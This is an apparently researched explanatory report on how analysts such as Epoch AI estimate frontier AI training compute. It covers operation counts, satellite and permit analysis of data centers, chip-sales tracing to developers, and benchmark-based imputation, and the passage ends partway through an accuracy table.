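Epoch AI counts operations whenever it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilization, which counting avoids. If a developer publishes the model's size and the number of training tokens, the remaining error comes from the approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a layer-by-layer count removes most of it. Epoch AI still advises doing both calculations where possible, because a large gap between them can reveal a mistake, such as using the total number of parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. For GPT-4, that mistake would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have taken 25,000 A100s more than 200 days at peak speed.

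For closed models, the preference for counting operations is mostly theoretical. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took more than 10^25 FLOP, and seven of them have figures that come from parameter counts and the size of the training data. Those seven are from Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai and the Saudi oil company Aramco, and none are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Counting requires the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, which are known only inside the company. Guesses about each can easily be off by a factor of several, and the errors multiply.

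Chips are harder to hide, because someone has to buy, house and power them. A hardware estimate can also be fairly good if the developer talks about its cluster. For Grok-3, Epoch AI used the training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk to estimate 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It labels this estimate "high-precision", as it does its count for Llama 3.1 405B.

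## Sizing data centers from satellite images, permits and power

Analysts without leaked information can still study the data centers that house the chips. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, training compute has grown mainly because developers built larger clusters. The largest now hold more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Data centers that large are visible in satellite images, and their owners need permits from local governments. Epoch AI uses the images and permits to estimate how much power a site can deliver to its computers, and then how many chips that power could run.

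### From construction site to megawatts

The search for a data center usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example in which staff read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, except that it has cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when land clearing begins and when roofs go on. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or finer.

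Cooling equipment is the most useful clue because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate is then:

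IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead is a little above 1 because the same units also remove heat from lights and power supplies. Staff counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and the model estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The towers' permitted water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute converts to about 212 MW.

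Few sites allow such a clean check. Product specifications suggest that Epoch AI's model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Its predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the figures Epoch AI had for comparison, but staff had tuned the model on some of those figures. They expect estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's staff applied their cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, though they can house tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite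 Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, which makes this step hard for others to repeat.

Permits provide a second estimate. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so data centers normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Owners often install enough backup to cover the site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less, so estimates based on generators alone can be too low. Gas turbines need permits too, and the applications may include blueprints. Grid operators sometimes announce large new connections. These documents are better evidence of plans than of what exists, since owners can delay or shrink a project after filing.

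Companies also publish figures. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI converts between chips and power with the formula

power = facility overhead × server overhead × watts per chip × number of chips

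An H100 draws up to 700 watts (W). An Nvidia server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts (kW), of which the chips use 5.6 kW and other parts, such as ordinary processors and memory, use the rest. The server overhead is therefore 10.2 / 5.6 ≈ 1.82. The facility overhead covers cooling and losses in power equipment, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's efficiency reports. One H100 needs 700 × 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 1,376 W in total, so 100 megawatts (MW) can run about 73,000 of them.

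This is near the top of the plausible range, because 1.08 is a yearly average for a very efficient company, and a data center needs enough power to cool its chips on the hottest day. In its data center work, Epoch AI uses a peak facility overhead of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for most others, and multiplies by a further 1.14 for computing equipment outside the servers. The answer also depends on what "100 MW" refers to.

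| What the 100 MW covers | Overheads | Power per H100 | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, average efficiency | 1.82 × 1.08 | 1.38 kW | 73,000 |
| Computing equipment only (IT power) | 1.82 × 1.14 | 1.45 kW | 69,000 |
| Whole site at peak, giant cloud company | 1.82 × 1.14 × 1.2 | 1.74 kW | 57,000 |
| Whole site at peak, other owner | 1.82 × 1.14 × 1.4 | 2.03 kW | 49,000 |

A press report that gives a site's megawatts without explaining them could thus be off by a factor of 1.5, in addition to any uncertainty about which chips the site uses. Actual power use also differs from capacity. In its study of Grok 4's resources, Epoch AI assumed that average power draw during training is about three quarters of the peak, so a cluster that averages 100 MW would need about 133 MW of capacity.

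The type of chip can matter more than the overheads, because newer chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips are in a building, so it assumes the ones the owner was buying about three months earlier, according to its separate estimates of chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the Memphis data center of SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, at 946 MW of IT power, with Nvidia Blackwell chips equivalent to 1.11 million H100s. That is about 1,180 H100-equivalents per MW, compared with 690 for a site full of H100s. An analyst who assumed H100s would underestimate the site's compute by about 40%.

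### Grok-3: a cluster the company talked about

For Grok-3, the chip count came from press reports, so there was no need to count cooling fans in satellite images. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had brought its Colossus data center in Memphis online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024 with 100,000 H100s, and that Musk said it had taken 122 days to build. Musk later announced that Grok-3's pretraining was complete and had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2's. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred from the timing that xAI had used Colossus. The model came out in February 2025, about five and a half months after Colossus came online.

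R&D World repeated a report that Grok-3 took around 200 million GPU-hours. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is 2,000 hours or 83 days each, which fits easily within the window. At the H100's peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, 200 million hours would yield 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would require 64% utilization, well above the usual 30% to 50%. At 35% utilization, the same hours would yield 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

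Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 have the same feature. It estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies 56% utilization. xAI may have trained in 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is twice as high, or the reported hours may leave something out. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as "often vague". Although xAI announced the size of its cluster, the total for Grok-3 is uncertain by a factor of almost two, mostly because it is unclear how long and how efficiently the chips ran. Both totals are well above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists Grok-3 as the first model in its data to pass that mark.

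### Goodyear and GPT-4.5

Microsoft's data center in Goodyear, Arizona, is a harder case, because neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has described the cluster behind GPT-4.5. Epoch AI based its range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s partly on images of this site. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, updated in July 2026, shows that the site had fewer chips than that from May to September 2024, the likely months of the training run. The first building opened in April 2023 with about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The second doubled the total when it opened in January 2025, after the run had probably ended. The site reached its current 205,000 in September 2025.

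With 29,000 H100s at 35% utilization, a run of 90 to 165 days would use 7.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's earlier range for the cluster gives 1.1 × 10^26 to 5.0 × 10^26. The lower figures are not far above the 6.4 × 10^25 inferred from GPT-4.5's test scores. They also overlap the top of the range for GPT-5, so the conclusion that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 would be weaker if Goodyear had been OpenAI's only site.

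The opening dates of the buildings may be wrong, because Epoch AI interpolated them between low-resolution satellite images. If the second building had opened eight months earlier, the site would have held 58,000 H100-equivalents during the GPT-4.5 training run, which is within the original estimated range. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, some of which may have been elsewhere.

The link between the site and the model is an inference. Epoch AI lists OpenAI only as a "likely" user of Goodyear, and Microsoft indicated in May 2026 that it had trained its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, there. An analyst therefore can't attribute all of Goodyear's later growth to OpenAI, though Microsoft's statement doesn't establish whether the two companies shared the site in 2024.

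### Huawei's site in Horinger

Chinese developers and chipmakers disclose little about their data centers, so satellite images are especially useful. In November 2026 Epoch AI examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, so the researchers concluded that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips and left them out of the estimate. Four completed buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, and the researchers used the cooling model to estimate their combined IT power at 286 MW.

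The researchers then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seemed to show condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the tower fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when blades move while the satellite takes its picture. Three of the four buildings showed signs of running. The fourth showed none, and a public disclosure implied that it was complete but not yet in use.

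Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips inside from Huawei's chip sales over time, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing speed of an H100, and the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The campus would then have taken 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold. That share is plausible, but so are the shares implied by a somewhat higher or lower total.

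This figure is based on only part of the estimated power capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding district. This reduces the total for the four buildings from 286 MW to about 217 MW, and the three in operation account for 170 MW of that. Many of the district's data centers are not Huawei's, and new AI buildings may well be fuller or emptier than the average. If Huawei had filled every rack, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

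The comparison with Colossus 2 is more secure because the Colossus 2 figure comes from company documents. Epoch AI took the number of chips from SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, which describes two clusters of 110,000 processors and a later expansion of at least 220,000. It then checked the resulting 946 MW of IT power against the cooling equipment, which could support about 850 MW, and the gas turbines, which could supply about 900 MW. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are 7% of Colossus 2's 1.11 million, or 3% to 13% when only Horinger's interval is applied. Epoch AI has also published a higher figure for Colossus 2, 1.475 million, which would lower the share to 5.5%.

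Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7% of its compute, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Comparing the two sites by cooling equipment or megawatts would therefore understate the gap by more than half. Horinger is still large enough for a frontier training run. At 35% utilization, its 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days. Cottier and Bye cite Huawei documentation indicating that the servers are designed mainly for training and running large models, though they think the campus probably serves many kinds of users.

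### How much a site reveals about a training run

Multiplying a site's chips by their speed, the time available and a realistic utilization gives an upper limit on the compute a training run could have used there. This limit can rule out some claims. For example, a claim that OpenAI trained a model with 10^27 FLOP at Goodyear in 2024 would be implausible, because the 29,000 H100s in Epoch AI's timeline would have needed about three years at 35% utilization.

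A training run can use far less compute than its data center could supply. By Lee's calculation, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month in December 2025, or about 70 in the time that GPT-4 took. That is about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4 and more than any known model has used. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that companies had kept building data centers while the growth in training runs slowed. The extra chips can run experiments or serve customers, and you can't tell these uses from training in a satellite image because the chips need cooling in every case.

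It can also be hard to tell which company uses a data center. AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud providers, and Epoch AI says the arrangement for a given site is often secret. It lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 but doesn't give each one's share. Users also change. Epoch AI's table of the largest data centers names Anthropic as the user of the original Colossus, even in the row for September 2024, when xAI was using it for Grok. Matching models to sites by that column would attribute Grok-3's cluster to Anthropic.

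The ceiling also applies only to the part of a run that took place at the site. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), writing for SemiAnalysis, call Google a "master of multi-datacenter-training". Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. The ceiling can also be too high if the chips at one site can't work together. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them.

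Adding up a developer's known sites can undercount its computing capacity, because many sites are unknown. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A developer could have trained a model partly or entirely at a site that outsiders haven't identified.

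## Tracing chip sales to the AI developers that use them

Epoch AI's records of individual data centers cover less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Chip sales data cover nearly all of it, because a handful of companies design almost every AI chip and most of them report revenue quarterly. But sales data don't show which developer ends up using each chip, so analysts need several more steps to trace the chips to developers.

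### Produced, sold, owned and used

Chips produced have left the factory, and chips count as sold once the chipmaker records revenue for them. Chips owned belong to the company that paid for them. Chips used run a particular developer's workloads, whether that developer owns or rents them.

The numbers of chips sold, running, owned and used by a developer can differ a lot. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but data centers need time to install new chips. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Google owned about 5 million of the total, yet its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used fewer than 2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used, since they rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave.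 Counting chips by owner would put both companies near zero, although OpenAI may have used more AI compute than any other developer. For this reason Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for sales, owners and users, and its *Data on AI Chip Owners* includes a warning that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use.

### One quarter of Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion (93%) from its data center division. The company did not publish a shipment count or an average price for its newest product, Vera Rubin (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so outsiders have to estimate chip numbers from revenue. Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. The table applies the same steps to the October quarter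 as an illustration, and its result is not a published Epoch AI estimate.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start with data center revenue | Nvidia's reported figure | $107.6 billion |
| Remove networking equipment | Computing products bring in 82% | $88.2 billion |
| Remove software and cloud services | Hardware is 97% of the remainder | $85.6 billion |
| Split by chip generation | Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion before the same deductions; the rest is the B300, a Blackwell chip | $15.9 billion for Rubin, $69.7 billion for the B300 |
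| Divide by price | $43,000 per B300, $65,000 per Rubin chip | 1.6 million B300s, 0.25 million Rubin chips |
| Convert to H100-equivalents | 2.53 per B300; Rubin gives the same speed per dollar | 4.1 million + 0.9 million = 5.0 million |

In one quarter, then, Nvidia sold about a quarter as much computing power as all chipmakers together had sold by the end of 2025.

The two deductions make little difference. Computing products have made up 80% to 85% of Nvidia's data center revenue in recent years, and Epoch AI estimates that hardware accounts for 95% to 99% of that revenue. In the quarter a year earlier, networking brought in $8.2 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, or about 16% of data center revenue.

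The split between generations is less certain. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports the $20 billion for Vera Rubin, a figure that may include the networking equipment inside the racks. Treating everything else as B300s is also a simplification, but a reasonable one, because the B300 already made up two thirds of Blackwell sales a year earlier. Cheaper chips made for the Chinese market used to complicate this step but probably no longer do, since Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no sales of data center computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

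Price causes the largest error in the chip count. Nvidia mostly sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and SemiAnalysis put a rack of the earlier B200s at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. Part of that pays for networking, and other companies supply some of the components, so Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300. The count is 1.8 million chips at the low end of the B300 price range and 1.4 million at the high end. These prices date from 2025, and memory has become more expensive since. If Nvidia has raised its prices by 10%, the count falls by 9%.

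The table's Rubin price is a guess, set at 1.5 times the B300's price. It affects the number of Rubin chips but not the H100-equivalents, which depend only on speed per dollar. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective per year. If Rubin improves on the B300's speed per dollar by that much, the quarter's total rises from 5.0 million to 5.3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's model can be checked against a public statement by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. He said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Blackwell is the better test, because Epoch AI had raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's figures. The model's Blackwell count was 15% too low. If it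 still undercounts by that much, the 1.6 million B300s in the table should be about 1.9 million.

Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately when he said 6 million Blackwell chips, so an analyst who missed this would have doubled the total. Analysts also make errors of their own. Epoch AI found a bug in its Nvidia code that had applied higher prices than intended to 2024 and 2025, which lowered its estimate of the number of chips.

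### Chips without a list price

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and pays the chip company Broadcom to turn the designs into finished products. Neither company publishes the price, so Epoch AI starts by estimating what a TPU costs to make, adding up the processor, its memory, the packaging that joins them and the remaining parts. The total for the seventh generation, TPU v7, is $4,600 to $5,500. Broadcom's gross margin is perhaps 60%, so Google pays the manufacturing cost divided by 0.4, or about $12,000 per chip.

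Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. The quarter ended on August 2. TIKR, an investment research site, reports that 73% of that revenue, or $12.2 billion, came from custom processors, which Broadcom makes for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If Google's TPUs account for 80% of the $12.2 billion and all of them are v7s, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs. A v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed in 8-bit numbers, so these equal about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. The 80% assumption is close to HSBC's forecast that Google would provide 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026.

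The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI's range for the v7 is $9,800 to $14,700, which gives 1 million chips at the lowest price and 660,000 at the highest. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 1.2 million. The product mix was also changing, as Broadcom had begun shipping a new generation, TPU v8i, and OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeno, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Anthropic also received v7s in high volume and may pay a different price from Google. Growth is easier to establish than the number of chips shipped. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that TPU compute shipments doubled from the previous quarter.

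Revenue is a poor guide to shares of computing power when some buyers pay so much less for it. On these assumptions, a dollar spent on TPUs buys more than three times as much peak speed as a dollar spent on B300s. Nvidia earned nearly nine times as much hardware revenue in the quarter as Broadcom's TPU business, but its chips provided less than three times as many H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure, because Epoch AI converts chips by peak 8-bit speed alone, and chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and in how well they work together.

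Amazon's Trainium chips are even harder to trace, because Amazon designs them in-house and rents them out or uses them itself, so there are no chip sales to count. Epoch AI first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from the data centers that held them. Two sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, appeared to hold about 1 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that these sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Its first published estimate was 2.5 million chips, but in February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million.

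A later version of the same model gave 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is near the bottom of the range. If Amazon's figure is right, the two sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips. That fits Epoch AI's assumptions only if Anthropic used nearly 90% of all Trainium2 chips and kept nearly all of its share at the two sites. Otherwise, the estimates of how many chips the sites held were too high.

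A check against chip supply would have supported the lower number. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, has limited capacity for packaging processors together with their memory, so a sales estimate that requires more packaging than TSMC could supply must be too high. Analysts track how much of this capacity each customer has reserved. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used these reservations to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis's production estimates imply that about 20% of all Trainium2 chips were made in 2024, which would bring the total to 1.4 million. Epoch AI now estimates the shares of the world's advanced processor, memory and packaging capacity that went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Supply checks are less precise over short periods, because chips are packaged some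 time before they reach customers.

### From buyers to owners

Chipmakers rarely name their customers. Nvidia divides its data center revenue into two groups: $60.1 billion in the October quarter came from hyperscale companies, meaning the giant cloud and internet firms, and $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Even a list of customers would not show who owns the chips, because server makers such as Dell and Supermicro buy many of them and resell them in servers. Nvidia may also record its revenue before the final owner receives the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers ownership from company disclosures and analysts' estimates of who bought what.

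Financial filings help most when a few customers provide most of a company's revenue. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, reported about $2 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026. Two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of it, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the two as almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, which had signed a $14.2 billion contract running through 2031, was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's average annual value. An analyst who counted the whole contract from the day it was announced would have overstated Meta's rented compute.

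Nvidia's annual report contains a similar clue about OpenAI. It mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, and OpenAI describes itself in those words. Nvidia gave no percentage, so the report doesn't show how large OpenAI's contribution was.

### From owners to users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presented estimates of all the compute that five developers each used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

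| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
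| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | The size of its Memphis data centers |

OpenAI's figure starts from an unusually direct disclosure by the company that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the hardware OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier. A longer delay between sale and use means that fewer of the efficient Blackwell chips were already running.

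A second way to estimate a developer's chip count is to divide its annual spending on rented compute by the price per chip-hour and the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives the average number of chips it rents. OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion for 2025 leads to an estimate of 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Annual spending is a poor guide to the number of chips on a single date when a fleet is growing fourfold a year, so Epoch AI relies on the power figures.

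Spending was the only usable evidence of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024. The company reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which suggests it was spending about $3.6 billion a year when 2024 ended. At $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, that paid for about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate for the end of 2025 rests on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. As a competitor, OpenAI has reasons to distort that figure, and Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's, but its power capacity was about three quarters of OpenAI's according to the memo. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip because it uses many TPUs and Trainiums. By Epoch AI's count, the Indiana site had about 470,000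 H100-equivalents, and the Mississippi site had perhaps 200,000 more. These figures make a total above 1 million plausible but aren't enough to establish it.

The estimates for Google and Meta depend on a guess about how each company divides its chips among its own uses. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI assumes 69% were running. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine learning compute served its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, mainly through businesses that pay to use Gemini, and 57% of the other half. That comes to 46% of the running chips, or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

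Meta also uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab uses 33% to 80% of the company's running chips, a range it describes as "vibe-sy". For both companies, better sales data would hardly narrow the final interval, because the main uncertainty is how they divide their chips between uses.

The five figures also cover slightly different things. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI leaves that compute out because OpenAI neither pays for it nor controls it. Including it could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total. Anthropic's figure does include the chips its cloud partners use to run Claude, because Anthropic pays for them. Under a uniform definition, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would be larger than the table shows.

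### Shares of the world's compute

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The range depends on how long chips take to install. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents are 11% of the 16 million that were running if installation takes three months, and 14.5% of the 12 million if it takes six. Uncertainty about OpenAI's own fleet widens the range to roughly 8% to 18%. Dividing by the 20 million sold instead gives 9%, which understates the share because some of those chips were not yet running.

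CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said weeks. But the relevant delay starts when Nvidia records a sale, which can be before the cloud company takes delivery.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million total. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to companies running freely downloadable models, and to systems that recommend content or generate images and video. These shares have since changed. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents that had been counted in SpaceXAI's total.

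Smuggled chips are counted in the world total but attributed to the wrong owner. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap resembles established cases of smuggling but doesn't prove it. It equals less than 3% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so it barely affects estimates for American developers, but it could greatly change an estimate for a Chinese one. At $35,000 per chip, a typical price for an H100 in a complete server, $3.2 billion would buy about 91,000 H100s, more than Huawei's campus at Horinger is thought to hold.

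### What a developer's total says about one run

A whole fleet sets an upper limit on a training run, as a single site does. At 35% utilization, 1.74 million H100-equivalents perform about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP a day, roughly Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5's final training run. In 90 days they would perform 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about ten times the largest run in Epoch AI's records.

No developer devotes its whole fleet to one final training run. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between R&D and serving customers, and final runs took only about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024. If both proportions held, all of OpenAI's final runs together would have received about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in those 90 days, a twentieth of the limit. The December figure would also badly overstate what was available for a model released in August, because OpenAI began 2025 with less than a quarter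 of the chips it had at the end. Final runs don't necessarily grow with the fleet either, since GPT-5's was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's even though OpenAI had been adding chips.

Fleet totals are also too large to show which of the leading developers have trained bigger models. SpaceXAI had the smallest of the five fleets, and a tenth of it could perform 10^26 FLOP in 54 days. Fleet size gives a useful upper limit on training compute only for much smaller companies. A developer with 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about 22 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, even if it used all its chips for that alone.

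## Inferring compute from benchmark scores and training loss

Chip counts give an upper bound on a training run's compute but don't show how close the developer came to it. A finished model provides other evidence, because anyone with access can test it. When Epoch AI has no useful information about a closed model's size or hardware, it infers the training compute from benchmark scores. This method, benchmark imputation, produced its figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other well-known models. Since November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their models' pretraining loss, which at first seems a better basis for the same inference.

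### From a test score to a compute figure

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks. Epoch AI collects scores on many of them, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and BigCodeBench (programming tasks). It needs scores for both the closed models and reference models whose compute is known, such as Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4.

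For each benchmark, staff plot the reference models' scores against the logarithm of their training compute and fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. This shape suits test scores, which rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off as they approach 100%. In its simplest form the curve is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where s is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and k sets how steeply the curve climbs. Solving for x gives the compute that corresponds to a score:

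x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k

Suppose the fit for one benchmark gave m = 24 and k = 1.5 (invented values). A closed model that scores 90% then has x = 24 + 2.197 / 1.5 ≈ 25.46, or about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A score of 88% would give 2.1 × 10^25, and 92% would give 4.2 × 10^25. Small differences in score matter much more near the top of the curve, where it is almost flat. A score of 97% corresponds to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP and 98% to 3.9 × 10^26, so one percentage point nearly doubles the estimate.

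Epoch AI makes one such estimate for each benchmark on which the closed model has a score, then takes the median. If five benchmarks gave 1.6, 2.4, 2.9, 4.5 and 11 × 10^25 FLOP, the median would be 2.9 × 10^25. The mean would be 4.5 × 10^25 because the highest value would pull it up. Staff then consider anything else they know about the developer's computing resources.

### Accuracy on models with known compute

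To check the procedure, Epoch AI removed a model with known compute from the reference set, refitted the curves, and estimated the model's compute from its scores. It also did this with the whole Llama 3 family removed at once.

| Removed from the reference set | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
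| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest model | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
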